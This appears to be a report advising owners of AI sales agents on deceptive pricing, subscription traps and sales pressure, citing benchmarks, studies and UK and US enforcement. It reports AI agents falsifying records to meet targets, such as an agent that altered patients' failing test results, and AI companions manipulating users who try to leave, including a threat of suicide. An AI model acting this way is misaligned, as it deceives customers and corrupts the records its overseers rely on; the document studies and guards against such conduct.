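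A smaller follow-up compared prompts meant to reduce the problem. The most effective one listed 12 rules based on human values, such as protecting users' economic interests and supporting their autonomy. With it, 38.9% of components contained deceptive designs, compared with 54.2% with no added rules and 48.6% with a plain instruction to avoid deceptive design. But the study tested only 72 components per prompt, and the differences weren't statistically significant. The improvement also came entirely from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other model, DeepSeek-V3, produced 17 deceptive components out of 36 with or without the values. Both models date from early 2025. The evidence that value-based prompts reduce deceptive design is therefore weaker than the evidence that sales goals increase it.

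*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on longer jobs than writing a web component, which is a single step. In each of its 40 simulated tasks, a performance target conflicts with rules the agent has to follow. In one, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial has to invite at least 50 a day. Only 30 patients meet the medical cut-off, another 25 narrowly miss it, and the agent can edit the records. The model MiniMax-M2.7 decided, without evidence, that the 25 results were data-entry errors and replaced them with passing values. Bank staff who simulated funding did much the same thing, since they also had a quota and could alter the records that showed whether they had met it.

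An updated version of the benchmark covers 12 models. The share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and nine models had rates of 25% or more. Each task came in two versions, one telling the agent to ensure the result and the other saying only that something important depended on it. Across 473 pairs of runs, agents broke the rules slightly less often under the second wording (139 runs) than under the first (159 runs).

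The task's setting could matter far more. In two tasks with nearly identical steps, agents manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal.

Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain most of the violations. When Li and colleagues later asked the models to judge their own runs, seven of the 11 that had broken rules recognised at least 82% of their violations as unethical. Newer models weren't reliably safer. The violation rate for OpenAI's models rose from 6.3% with GPT-5.1 to 21.2% with GPT-5.5, so a firm that upgrades its agent's model should test the mandate again. The benchmark is a stress test with loopholes built in, and other AI models scored the runs without human checks, so it can't show how often agents break rules in real firms.

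A much smaller test suggests that instructing an AI agent more strongly to seek profit may reduce its profit. In *When Guardrails Look Effective* (Zhu and Chang, 2026), a language model sold hotel rooms to a simulated buyer. With an ordinary "self-interested" instruction, the seller's average profit was 57.5. With stronger profit language it fell to 33.8, even though the seller asked more questions to find out how much the buyer would pay.

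This proves little, because each figure comes from six conversations, two with each of three buyers, and the model was older and fairly small. Results in the same simulation also varied widely between runs. The four largest gains from a set of marketplace rules averaged 229 in single runs but 37.6 when Zhu and Chang ran those cases three more times. They don't conclude that stronger profit instructions generally reduce profit.

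### Which parts of the comparison hold

Employees at Wells Fargo feared dismissal, and an AI agent has no job to lose. The case may still apply to agents, because the benchmark suggests that fear wasn't essential to the fraud. Agents in the benchmark falsified records without any threat to themselves, although some prompts did warn that a project might fail. Li and colleagues think that pressure to reach a target can override a model's safety constraints because its training also rewards following instructions and being helpful.

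Other parts of the Wells Fargo case apply more directly to AI agents. An agent can be given a target that counts bad sales as good ones, and it may be able to alter the data its owner uses to judge it. The owner can also repeat the bank's mistake of treating each failure separately, as the bank did when it dismissed employees but kept its sales goals. For example, an owner might remove the fake timer one week and a false discount the next, but leave the instruction to "raise revenue" in place.

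An agent could do more harm than a dishonest banker because it can apply the same tactic to every customer at once. There may also be nobody to object to its goals, as regional managers at Wells Fargo did for years. But an owner can test an agent on simulated customers before launch and rewrite its mandate in minutes, whereas Wells Fargo took 14 years after the first warnings to abandon its sales goals.

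### A rewritten mandate for the fitness service

Some principals prefer a vague goal because it spares them from knowing how the agent meets it. The owner of the fitness service could replace "raise revenue" with this:

| Part | Instruction to the agent |
|---|---|
| Goal | Raise revenue from subscribers who know what they are paying for and want to keep it. There is no figure you must reach. If you find no acceptable way to raise revenue, report that. |
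| Forbidden means | Do not make false claims, including false deadlines. Show the full $48 wherever you show a price. Do not make cancelling harder than signing up. Do not alter the records we use to judge your work. |
| Measures to watch | With each revenue report, give the share of cancellation requests completed the same day, refunds, complaints, and payments from subscribers who have not used the service for 30 days. |
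| When to stop and ask | Ask before you change prices or the cancellation process, or choose customers for an offer by how much they spend. Ask if a tactic would stop working once customers understood it, or if revenue rises while another measure gets worse. |

The goal has no fixed number because an unreachable target caused much of the harm at Wells Fargo, and because the benchmark agents broke rules when honest work fell short of a target. The agent can report failure, so it has an honest way to finish the job. The extra measures would expose tactic B, because same-day cancellations would fall sharply as revenue rose.

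This mandate rules out tactics A, B and C, and the agent would have to ask about tactic D. But the owner can't rely on the wording alone, because the agents in the benchmark also had written rules and many broke them. The payment system, which the agent can't edit, should supply the figures wherever possible. The agent can draft a new cancellation page, but only a person should be able to publish it.

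## Checking prices: fees added late and prices split into parts

The rewritten mandate tells the agent to show the full $48 wherever it shows a price. This rules out tactic A, which is a form of drip pricing, where a seller advertises part of the price and reveals compulsory charges later in the purchase. In a partitioned price, the seller shows several parts instead of one total. A seller can partition a price without dripping it, for example by advertising "$40 plus an $8 platform fee" from the start and leaving customers to add them up. Politicians and journalists often call such charges "junk fees", a loose term for compulsory fees that buy the customer nothing extra.

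### When a split price is harmless

Sellers sometimes have good reasons to split a price. A shop can't work out a distance-based delivery charge until it has an address, and sales taxes vary from place to place. Optional extras belong outside the headline price, because most customers may not want them. An itemised list beside a clear total also helps customers see what they are paying for.

The main test of whether a charge is compulsory is whether a customer can buy the advertised product without paying it. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) give examples in *Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees Frequently Asked Questions*. A comedy club's 3% credit card fee is optional if the club also takes cash, but an online ticket seller's 3% fee is compulsory if customers have no other practical way to pay. A hotel's resort fee is also compulsory if the hotel drops it only for guests who notice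 and object.

A pre-ticked box has a similar effect. Marks Electrical, a UK appliance retailer, preselected paid recycling and packaging removal. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the retailer charged nearly 40,000 customers for these services without their express agreement.

### Why late fees work

Customers accept a late fee partly because they anchor on the low first price. By the time the fee appears, they have also spent time choosing a plan and typing in details, and many people dislike wasting that effort. If they leave, they have to start again on another site, where a fee may also appear at the end.

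Someone who would have chosen a rival at $44 may therefore be acting sensibly by paying $48 once they reach the last screen, because saving $4 a month may not seem worth another search. The seller gains by getting the customer that far with a price of $40.

### Experiments on split prices

Morwitz, Greenleaf and Johnson (1998), in *Divide and Prosper*, ran the first academic tests of partitioned prices. Splitting a price into parts led people to remember a lower total cost and increased demand. Students also reacted less to a surcharge shown as a percentage than to one shown as a dollar amount, probably because a percentage takes more effort to work out.

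Later studies found that the effect varies. *A Multi-Method Examination of Partitioned Pricing*, a dissertation that pooled 149 results from 43 studies with 12,878 participants, found that it depends partly on how much benefit people see in the surcharge. In *Partitioned pricing*, Burman (2004) found that people who enjoy thinking things through rated a split price as better value than a single price if the surcharge seemed reasonable, and as worse value if it didn't. The others responded the same way to both. That result is some evidence against the view that split prices work mainly on careless buyers. It also suggests that a vaguely named "platform fee" could put off the fitness service's more careful visitors.

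### The StubHub experiment

*Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analyses a test of late fees that StubHub, an American site where people resell event tickets, ran on its customers. Since January 2014, the site had shown the full price from the first page, including its fee of about 15%. From 19 to 31 August 2015, it randomly assigned half of its US visitors to a version that showed the ticket price alone and added the fee at checkout. Several million people took part. Sellers couldn't charge the two groups different prices, so the display probably caused any difference in what the groups bought.

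Visitors who saw the fee late were 14.1% more likely to buy at least once, and they brought in 20.6% more revenue. Buyers also spent 5.4% more on average. Blake and colleagues attribute at least 28% of the revenue gain to people buying better seats, because a hidden percentage fee makes an expensive ticket look like more of a bargain. More of the late-fee visitors left at the checkout, when the fee appeared, but not enough to cancel the gain. Fewer than a quarter went back to look for cheaper seats.

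Experience protected people only slightly. Among those who had visited StubHub at least ten times, adding fees late still raised revenue by 15%. On 1 September 2015, StubHub began adding fees late across the whole site. Over the next three months, buyers who had already seen fees added late in the test spent about as much as buyers who were new to the practice, so the earlier experience apparently hadn't taught them to allow for the fees.

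Adding fees late didn't appear to drive buyers away either. Buyers who were shown the fees late were 3.3% less likely to stop using the site over the following year. Among customers who had logged in before the test, the gap was only 0.65% and not statistically significant. Blake and colleagues advise caution about these results because a first purchase also teaches people whether a site is reliable.

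An earlier StubHub test, in 2012, covered 99 soccer matches. Customers were about 12% less likely to buy tickets for the 33 matches whose listings showed full prices, though with so few matches the result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

A German experiment with more than 34,000 customers of a large cinema found no overall effect from hiding the surcharge for 3D films until the checkout (Dertwinkel-Kalt, Köster and Sutter, 2019). More people started a purchase when the surcharge was hidden, but more of them dropped out when they saw the total. The researchers argued that fees added late have little effect online because leaving a page is so easy, although StubHub's customers could leave just as easily.

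The difference may come from what people were buying. A filmgoer usually has one film in mind, while a StubHub buyer compares many seats and has to work out the fee for each. The fitness service sells one plan at one price, which makes it more like the cinema.

### Why one honest seller can lose

For 20 months StubHub advertised full prices, with prominent notices that they included all fees, while Ticketmaster and other platforms added fees at the checkout. A ticket that cost $115 including fees on every site would have been listed at $115 on StubHub and $100 elsewhere. StubHub stopped advertising full prices the day after its test ended.

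In the experiment, StubHub's revenue per visitor was about 17% lower when it showed full prices from the start than when it added fees late, a loss few firms would accept for long. The experiment can't show how many customers StubHub had lost to other sites, because everyone in it had already come to StubHub.

A rule that binds every seller removes the disadvantage, because customers can then compare full prices. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, makes this argument in its price transparency guidance, *Unfair commercial practices* (2025). The FTC takes a similar view, according to National Law Review's *FTC Rule on Unfair or Deceptive "Junk" Fees FAQs* (2025).

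### The law in the United States

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees* (2025) took effect on 12 May 2025. It applies only to live-event tickets and short-term lodging, a much narrower scope than the FTC first proposed. A business that shows a price for either must give the total and display it more prominently than other prices. The total may leave out government charges, shipping and optional extras, but the business has to disclose them before it asks for payment. It must also say what each fee is for and avoid vague names such as "service fee". Each violation can cost up to $53,088, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Junk fees under fire*.

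The FTC alleged that StubHub still showed prices without all the compulsory fees during the rule's first three days, just as demand rose for National Football League tickets. FTC staff sent the company a warning letter on 14 May 2025, and StubHub fixed the problem by the next day, according to a statement by the FTC's chairman in Consumer Finance Monitor's *StubHub to pay 10 million for failing to disclose full price of tickets* (2026). In April 2026 the company agreed to pay $10 million, which will go to people who bought tickets during those three days.

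The fitness service sells neither tickets nor lodging, so the rule doesn't cover it. That doesn't make tactic A safe for its owner to approve, because the FTC can also act against misleading prices under the much older FTC Act, as it did against StubHub. Stricter state laws also remain in force. Since July 2024, California has barred most businesses from advertising prices that leave out compulsory fees. Local officials can sue too. The attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued StubHub over hidden fees in August 2024, according to the website Deceptive Design.

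### The law in the UK and its first cases

UK law is much broader. Under section 230 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, a seller who tells consumers about a product and its price must give the total price, including every unavoidable charge. Gough Square Chambers (2025), a group of barristers, points out that the Act doesn't expressly prohibit drip pricing or partitioned pricing. The CMA derives both prohibitions from the duty to give the total price. It allows a partitioned price only where the seller can't reasonably calculate the total in advance.

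The duty clearly covers tactic A. The law firm RPC explains in *CMA consults on draft price transparency guidance under the DMCCA* that the advertised price of a rolling monthly contract, such as a gym membership, must include all compulsory charges for the month. The fitness service would therefore have to advertise $48 in the UK. The UK is also stricter than the US about delivery fees. Wraight (2026) reports in *CMA tells online retailers to show mandatory delivery fees in the headline price* that the total must include unavoidable delivery fees at every stage of a purchase.

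Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to order refunds and fine a firm up to 10% of its global turnover, or £300,000 if that is higher. Firms can appeal to a court. According to *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026), the CMA opened cases against eight businesses in November 2025 and had settled seven by mid-October 2026. The table shows the outcomes for five of them, two of which share an owner. The figures come from the CMA's announcements about the AA, StubHub UK and Gold's Gym, and from Mayer Brown for Marks Electrical.

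| Business | Conduct | Fine | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA and BSM driving schools | Added a £3 booking fee late | £4.2 million | Over £760,000 |
| StubHub UK | Added compulsory fees at the checkout | £889,200 | Over £590,000 |
| Marks Electrical | Preselected paid extras | £720,000 | About £600,000 |
| Gold's Gym | Displayed a compulsory joining fee unlawfully | £45,000 | Joining fees of affected customers |

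All of them received a 40% reduction in their fines for admitting the breach and settling early. Gold's Gym is the closest match to the fitness service. The CMA opened that case because it suspected the company of leaving the joining fee out of its advertised prices and adding it partway through sign-up.

The eighth business, the ticket site viagogo, has not settled. On 19 November 2026 the CMA (2026) announced a provisional finding that viagogo had added taxes and booking fees late. The company can respond before the CMA makes a final decision. The CMA is also investigating Bannatyne Health Club and two travel firms, according to EconoTimes' *UK Watchdog Opens Pricing Investigations Into Gym and Travel Firms* (2026), but has made no findings against them.

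For the AA, the fine and refunds together cost about six and a half times as much as the refunds alone. But most sellers who hide fees never face a case. UK government research in 2023 found that 46% of online businesses used at least one dripped fee, while the CMA had opened only 20 investigations of all kinds by October 2026. AI agents may improve detection. Osborne Clarke's *CMA issues first fines under its new UK direct consumer enforcement powers* (2026) attributes the early cases to agents that the CMA used to check online purchases at scale.

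### What tactic A would earn and cost

If adding the fee late raised the fitness service's sign-ups by 14.1%, as at StubHub, the monthly total would go from 5,000 to 5,705. The extra 705 people would pay $33,840 in their first month. StubHub's larger revenue gain of 20.6% wouldn't apply, because the fitness service has no more expensive plan for visitors to choose. The effect could be bigger, since the $8 fee adds 20% to the advertised price and StubHub's added about 15%. If customers responded as they did at the German cinema, there would be no gain.

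The buyers' losses would be smaller than the firm's extra revenue. The 705 extra customers would sign up at $40 but not at $48, because the service is worth less than $48 to them or they would have found a better deal elsewhere. Each loses at most $8 a month, so together they lose at most $5,640 in the first month, or about half that if their losses are spread evenly between nothing and $8. The loss repeats every month until they cancel. Visitors who give up at the last screen lose only time, but there are more of them than people who would complain to a regulator about $8.

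A refund order would cost the service more than the extra revenue from the misleading display. If it had to return the fee to everyone who signed up under that display, as Gold's Gym must with its joining fees, it would owe $8 to each of 5,705 new customers, or $45,640 for the first month. Any fine would be extra, and with annual revenue of $57.6 million, the UK maximum would be $5.76 million.

### How to audit a price display

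The CMA offers businesses a "3 Step Pricing Check", which Osborne Clarke's *Consumer law* (2026) sets out. Sellers should show the total price up front, include all mandatory charges and, if they can't give a total yet, make clear how customers can work it out. A principal whose agent writes its own pages and messages needs a fuller check:

1. List every place where the agent shows a price, including advertisements, emails and chat messages.
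2. Go through a purchase as a new customer, decline every extra, and write down the first price and the last. Do the same as a returning customer. The AA's site showed its booking fee to these two groups in different ways, and an agent running tests may show different pages to different visitors.
3. Account for any difference between the two prices. A sales tax that depends on the customer's address may explain it. At the fitness service, the difference is $8 and every subscriber has to pay it, so tactic A fails here.
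4. Look for extras that the agent has already selected. Count them in the total unless the customer has to choose them.
5. Check that the total is the most prominent price on every screen and that the name of each fee tells the customer what it pays for.
6. Save screenshots, and repeat the check whenever the agent changes a price, a page or a message template.

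## Checking sign-up and cancellation

A customer who sees the full $48 before buying can still end up paying it for months after they stop wanting the service. A subscription trap is a subscription that customers can start easily, often without knowing it, but find hard to end. It relies on what American lawyers call a negative option, which *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) defines as any sales term that treats a customer's silence as consent to be charged. Ordinary subscriptions work this way too, and many people like not having to renew every month. A subscription becomes a trap when the customer's silence doesn't mean they want to keep paying.

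### How a subscription trap earns money

Some customers subscribe without meaning to. They press a button that promises free delivery or a cheap one-off purchase, and the recurring charge appears only in small print. Others start a free trial that requires a card number and becomes a paid plan unless they cancel in time. If the fitness service gave 1,000 people a free month, and 200 of them decided not to buy but forgot to cancel, the first charge to those 200 would bring in $9,600.

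Subscriptions keep renewing whether or not anyone uses the service. Customers who notice the charge may find that cancelling takes longer than they expected, and the company makes money from the delay. People who never knew they had subscribed are especially easy to keep, because they have no reason to look for the charge.

### How much forgetting is worth

Payments from forgetful customers look the same as payments from satisfied ones, but Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, separated them by studying what happened when customers' payment cards expired or were lost or stolen. Subscribers usually have to enter the new card's details to keep the service, so that month, doing nothing ends the subscription instead of renewing it.

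The researchers used records from a large American card network to follow 635,021 subscriptions to ten services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers, from 2017 to 2021. The services lost about two of every 100 original subscribers in an ordinary month, but about eight a month in the two months around a card replacement. Few people seem to have moved the payment to another card, since the number of grocery purchases on the same accounts soon returned to its earlier level.

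Einav and colleagues then built a model to estimate how much subscribers' inattention raised sellers' revenue. In the model, a subscriber's interest in a service rises and falls. Each month, the subscriber either thinks about the subscription and keeps it only if it is worth the price, or doesn't think about it and keeps paying. The chance of thinking about it averaged 18% a month and ranged from under 5% to 50% across the ten services. The model estimated that sellers earned 87% more on average than they would have if subscribers had thought about their subscriptions every month. The gain ranged from 14% to 230%, and at the service with the largest gain, the average subscription lasted 14.2 months instead of 3.9.

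At the average rate, a fitness subscriber who lost interest for good would make about 4.6 more payments before cancelling, or roughly $220.

The card data could also mean that people notice the charge but don't think cancelling is worth the trouble. A model built on that assumption put the average revenue gain at 120%. Einav and colleagues suspect that inattention matters more, but they call the evidence circumstantial. The cause affects the remedy, because reminders help people who forget, while easier cancellation helps people put off by the effort.

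Both estimates take the number of sign-ups as given. If people expect to forget to cancel, fewer will subscribe, as a field experiment at a European newspaper found. Some of the losses at card replacement may also be accidental, since about a fifth of the accounts that stopped paying for at least two months eventually resumed.

Requiring subscribers to confirm every six months that they want to continue would remove 45% of the extra revenue in the inattention model and 48% in the other.

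A/B testing could lead an AI agent to this revenue without any deceptive design. A monthly email telling subscribers how often they have trained would prompt some of them to cancel, so the email would show up as a loss in the test. The rewritten mandate's figure for payments from inactive subscribers would make this visible.

### Amazon Prime's cancellation flow

A retention flow is the set of steps a firm puts between a customer's request to cancel and the cancellation. The best-documented example belonged to Amazon Prime, a paid membership that includes fast delivery and video. Amazon named it "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War, and used it in the United States from 2016 to April 2023. The FTC's *Complaint* (2023) against the company describes the route for someone starting from Amazon's home page on a computer:

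1. The member opened the account menu, found "Prime Membership" eleventh in the third column of links, and clicked it.
2. On the next page, the member clicked "Manage Membership" and then "End Membership", the last of three options. This button opened the retention flow and did not end the membership.
3. The first page of the flow summarised how the member had used Prime, with links to deals, films and music. At the bottom were "Remind Me Later", "Continue to Cancel" and "Keep My Benefits".
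4. The second page offered other payment plans and discounts, beside a warning that cancelling would affect items tied to the membership. The member had to choose "Continue to Cancel" again.
5. The third page had five options, which were to get a reminder, stay, pause, end the membership on the renewal date or "End Now". Only "End Now", at the bottom, cancelled immediately.

Cancelling took at least six clicks, or eight on a phone, while joining took one or two. Clicking a link to a deal or a film took members out of the cancellation process without ending their membership. People who had joined through Amazon's television devices couldn't cancel on them.

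Few of these screens would look alarming on their own. Reminders, discounts and the option to pause can all help a customer. The FTC objected to making people go through so many screens after they had decided to leave.

According to Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime*, leaked internal documents showed Prime cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced the Iliad flow. Amazon told Vice that the FTC's claims were false. The figure compares two periods, so other changes may explain part of the fall. At the fitness service, a 14% drop would mean 700 fewer cancellations a month. The agent's forecast for tactic B is 2,000 fewer, so its chat would have to stop nearly three times the share of cancellations that Iliad did.

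### The case and the settlement

The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 under the FTC Act and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a 2010 law on online subscriptions. ROSCA requires a seller to disclose the terms clearly before taking payment details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

Amazon argued that ROSCA didn't apply to Prime because members actively joined by clicking a button. A federal judge rejected this argument on 17 September 2025 and ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing information before it disclosed all the important terms. He left whether cancellation was "simple" for the trial, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). The parties settled eight days later, so the case didn't establish how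 many clicks a company can require to cancel.

Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people, and cited internal documents in which managers discussed the problem. Under the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2025), Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but it must disclose the price and renewal terms on its sign-up pages and offer a clear button for declining, which can't say "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Cancelling must not be difficult, costly, confusing or time-consuming, and must be possible through the same medium members used to join.

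The order also gave automatic refunds of up to $51 to people who had joined through the disputed pages and used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period. Others who had used no more than ten could file a claim, including people who had started to cancel online but not finished and people who had accepted a "Save Offer" by mistake.

The order uses "Save Offer" for any attempt to keep a departing customer, including giving reasons to stay. It does not ban such offers, but it treats an abandoned cancellation as a possible harm. That would apply to everyone who gives up on cancelling during tactic B's chat.

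### The Genesis Tech complaint

In June 2026, the FTC brought a case against Genesis Tech, a business much more like the fitness service. Its products include the fitness and nutrition apps MadMuscles, Harna and Unimeal, along with PDF tools and horoscope readings. The complaint names 15 corporations and eight individuals, according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Cracks Down on Alleged Quarter Billion Dollar Subscription Trap Enterprise* (2026). A federal court has temporarily halted the alleged practices but has not decided the case.

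The FTC alleges that the companies advertised products as free or as cheap one-time purchases and hid the recurring charges in the smallest print on the page. It also accuses them of charging people twice, adding products without consent, leaving the cancellation option out of some websites and apps, and continuing to bill customers after confirming that they had cancelled.

Davis+Gilbert's *FTC Continues Crackdown on Subscription Businesses* (2026), a law firm's commentary, concludes that the FTC is judging the whole path from the first advertisement to the cancellation page. Phrases such as "total due today" can mislead even when they are true, and a clear disclosure at checkout may not correct an impression that an earlier page created. An AI agent may write each of these pages as a separate task, so a principal who reviews them one at a time could miss their combined effect.

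### The state of the rules

In late 2024, the FTC adopted a "click to cancel" rule that would have required firms to make cancelling as easy as signing up. Gym companies, marketing firms and insurers sued (Bode, 2026, *NYC Passes Click To Cancel Rules As Lina Khan Lives On*). The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the rule on 8 July 2025, days before it was due to take effect.

The court objected to the FTC's procedure. Federal law requires the agency to publish a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives for any rule with an economic effect of $100 million or more. The FTC skipped the analysis because it wrongly estimated that the effect would be smaller, which deprived businesses of a chance to comment on the analysis, according to National Law Review's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC's "Click-to-Cancel" Negative Option Rule* (2025). The decision left ROSCA, state laws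 and a narrower FTC rule from 1973 in force, according to Mayer Brown's *Click-to-Cancelled! Eighth Circuit Vacates Federal Trade Commission's Revised Negative Option Rule* (2025). The law firm notes that California and New York already regulate automatic renewals in detail.

The FTC started again on 11 March 2026 with an advance notice, the first formal stage of making a rule. It included no draft text and asked whether a new rule is necessary, according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026). The public had until 13 April to comment. Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026) notes that the agency could then propose a rule, suggest narrower amendments or take no further action.

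New York City moved faster, with Mayor Zohran Mamdani announcing a click-to-cancel rule in July 2026. *New York City Makes It Easy to Cancel Subscriptions* (Bhat, 2026) describes it as the first by an American city. Since 1 October, firms have had to make subscriptions as easy to cancel as they are to sign up for (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*). If joining the fitness service takes two clicks, a long cancellation chat would break this rule.

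In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the law that requires total prices, also sets up a regime for subscriptions. The government first planned to start it in spring 2026 and then postponed it to autumn 2026 at the earliest. Under the regime, sellers must:

- give the key terms separately and clearly before the customer commits;
- send a reminder before a free or discounted trial turns into full payment, and regular reminders after that;
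- allow 14 days to withdraw after sign-up, and again after a trial becomes paid or a contract renews for a year or more;
- let customers leave in a straightforward way, without steps that are not reasonably necessary, and online if they joined online.

A reminder is weaker than the six-monthly confirmation that Einav and colleagues modelled, because a subscriber who ignores it keeps paying.

### When an AI agent tries to keep a customer

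Firms have long trained call-centre staff to talk customers out of leaving. An AI agent can have that conversation with all 5,000 people who ask to cancel each month and change its argument for each of them.

A single offer to a customer who is cancelling is fair if it is true, it comes with the choice to cancel, and the customer can refuse it in one word. A subscriber who is leaving because of the price may be glad to hear of a cheaper plan.

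Repeated questions are different because the customer has already decided to cancel. If the agent asks for a reason, then asks about that reason, then suggests a pause, each answer only leads to another step. Making the customer feel guilty gives them no information about the service and usually relies on their politeness. Telling them that they will lose their training history is useful if the service deletes it, but a lie if the service keeps it.

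An agent can also refuse to act by pretending to misunderstand or by sending the customer elsewhere. Sometimes the firm's setup causes the refusal. An agent that is allowed to change a customer's plan but not end it will obstruct every cancellation, however polite its wording.

### What AI companions do when users say goodbye

The most direct evidence on such tactics comes from AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps reply when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app.

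Together, five of the apps replied manipulatively in 374 of 1,000 cases (37.4%). The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, never replied manipulatively. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer, pressed for an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, ignored the goodbye, or described physically holding the user back.

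De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 people. Each participant talked to a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or a manipulative reply. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Companion's reply | Messages sent after goodbye | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Hint at something the user would miss | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
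| Holding the user back | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Pressing for an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Claiming to need the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

Every tactic kept people longer, but they didn't enjoy themselves more. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger led some people to write back to object. Among participants who replied after a manipulative message, about 75% repeated that they wanted to leave and 43% were polite about it. A customer who keeps answering in a retention chat may therefore be trying to leave politely, and a firm that counts replies as interest would misread them.

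In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the same replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale from 0 to 100. Holding the user back scored 74 and claiming to need the user scored 70, compared with 46 for a neutral reply. The hint, which was the most effective tactic, scored 43, no worse than neutral. Because it didn't appear to drive customers away, a firm may not learn about it from complaints or lost customers.

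These experiments measured how long people stayed in a chat, with no money at stake and no subscription to cancel. They show that a reply sent when someone says goodbye can delay them, but not how many paying customers it would keep, since a person who lingers for 98 seconds may still cancel.

Longer relationships may give an agent more ways to keep a user from leaving. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman planned to delete the app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her doubt her decision. Another tried to break up with a possessive companion, which replied that it would kill itself if she left. She said this scared her, although she knew it wasn't a real person.

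Chen and Hiniker call such designs "Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns" because they exploit, for the product's benefit, people's urge to build and look after relationships. Their study used a small group of volunteers, so it can't show how common the behaviour is. It is also hard to tell how much of it the companies intended. For example, another user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a book character with a mental illness. A firm that gives its agent a friendly personality could produce similar behaviour without intending to.

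### A script for tactic B

The fitness service should keep its cancel button. The table gives wording the owner could approve, and wording the owner should reject, for an agent that also handles requests in a chat.

| Situation | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks to cancel | "I can cancel that now. You'll have access until 30 June and we won't charge you again. If price is the reason, you could stay for three months at $30 a month, all fees included. Shall I cancel?" A "Cancel now" button appears below. | "Oh no! Before we go any further, what made you think of leaving?" |
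| The customer declines the offer | "Your subscription is cancelled. I've emailed you a confirmation." | "Are you sure? You'll lose all your progress. How about a pause instead?" |
| The customer stops replying | The agent cancels and emails a confirmation with a link to undo it. | "We didn't hear back from you, so we've kept your membership active." |
| The customer mentions illness | "I'm sorry to hear that. I've cancelled your subscription, and there's nothing else you need to do." | "This is when you need us most. Your coach will be so disappointed." |

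The agent may make one offer, in the same message that tells the customer it can cancel. After that, it must cancel without another question if the customer refuses, repeats the request, leaves the chat or doesn't answer within ten minutes. It must skip the offer if the customer mentions illness, bereavement or money trouble, or says they never knowingly subscribed. When a message is unclear, such as "how do I cancel?", the agent should explain how to cancel and ask once whether the customer wants it done now.

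The instruction about silence removes tactic B's income, because it cancels the subscriptions of the 2,000 people who would have given up. A few may have changed their minds, but they can undo the cancellation with one click, whereas an unwanted subscription would cost a customer $144 over three months.

As with the mandate, the owner should back up the wording with ordinary software outside the language model that records each request, starts the ten-minute clock and stops the next charge. Before launch, the owner should sign up and cancel on both a phone and a computer, count the steps in each process, and check that the payment system has stopped billing.

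## Checking sales pressure, on screens and in conversation

An agent that is forbidden to obstruct cancellations can still press people to buy. Some pressure is legitimate. If the fitness service's price rises on 1 February, a visitor in late January benefits from knowing. For each message, the owner has to check whether the claim is true and whether the agent accepts a refusal.

### True and false urgency

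Claims about time, stock and popularity are statements of fact, so the owner can check them against records that the agent can't edit.

| Claim | True if | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| "Offer ends in 10:00" | The price changes for everyone when the clock reaches zero | Open the page on two devices an hour apart, and let one clock run out |
| "Only 3 left" | The shop had three when the customer read the message | Compare the message with the stock records |
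| "41 people are looking at this plan" | 41 people had the page open | Compare the number with the visitor logs |
| "Most members at your level buy this" | More than half of them did | Work out the share from the sales records |

An online subscription can't run out, so a low-stock notice for one is false unless the service limits places, for instance in a live class. A true notice can also mislead, as when a shop says "Only three left at this price" but has hundreds more for a dollar extra. Popularity claims are the hardest for a customer to check. In 2019, researchers who crawled 11,000 shopping sites found pages whose code generated such messages at random.

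Designers use the term "confirmshaming" for refusal buttons worded to make customers feel guilty, such as "No, I'd rather stay unfit". These buttons contain no factual claim to check, but the owner can test the wording by changing it to "No thanks". If the customer loses no information, the original wording was only there to make refusing unpleasant.

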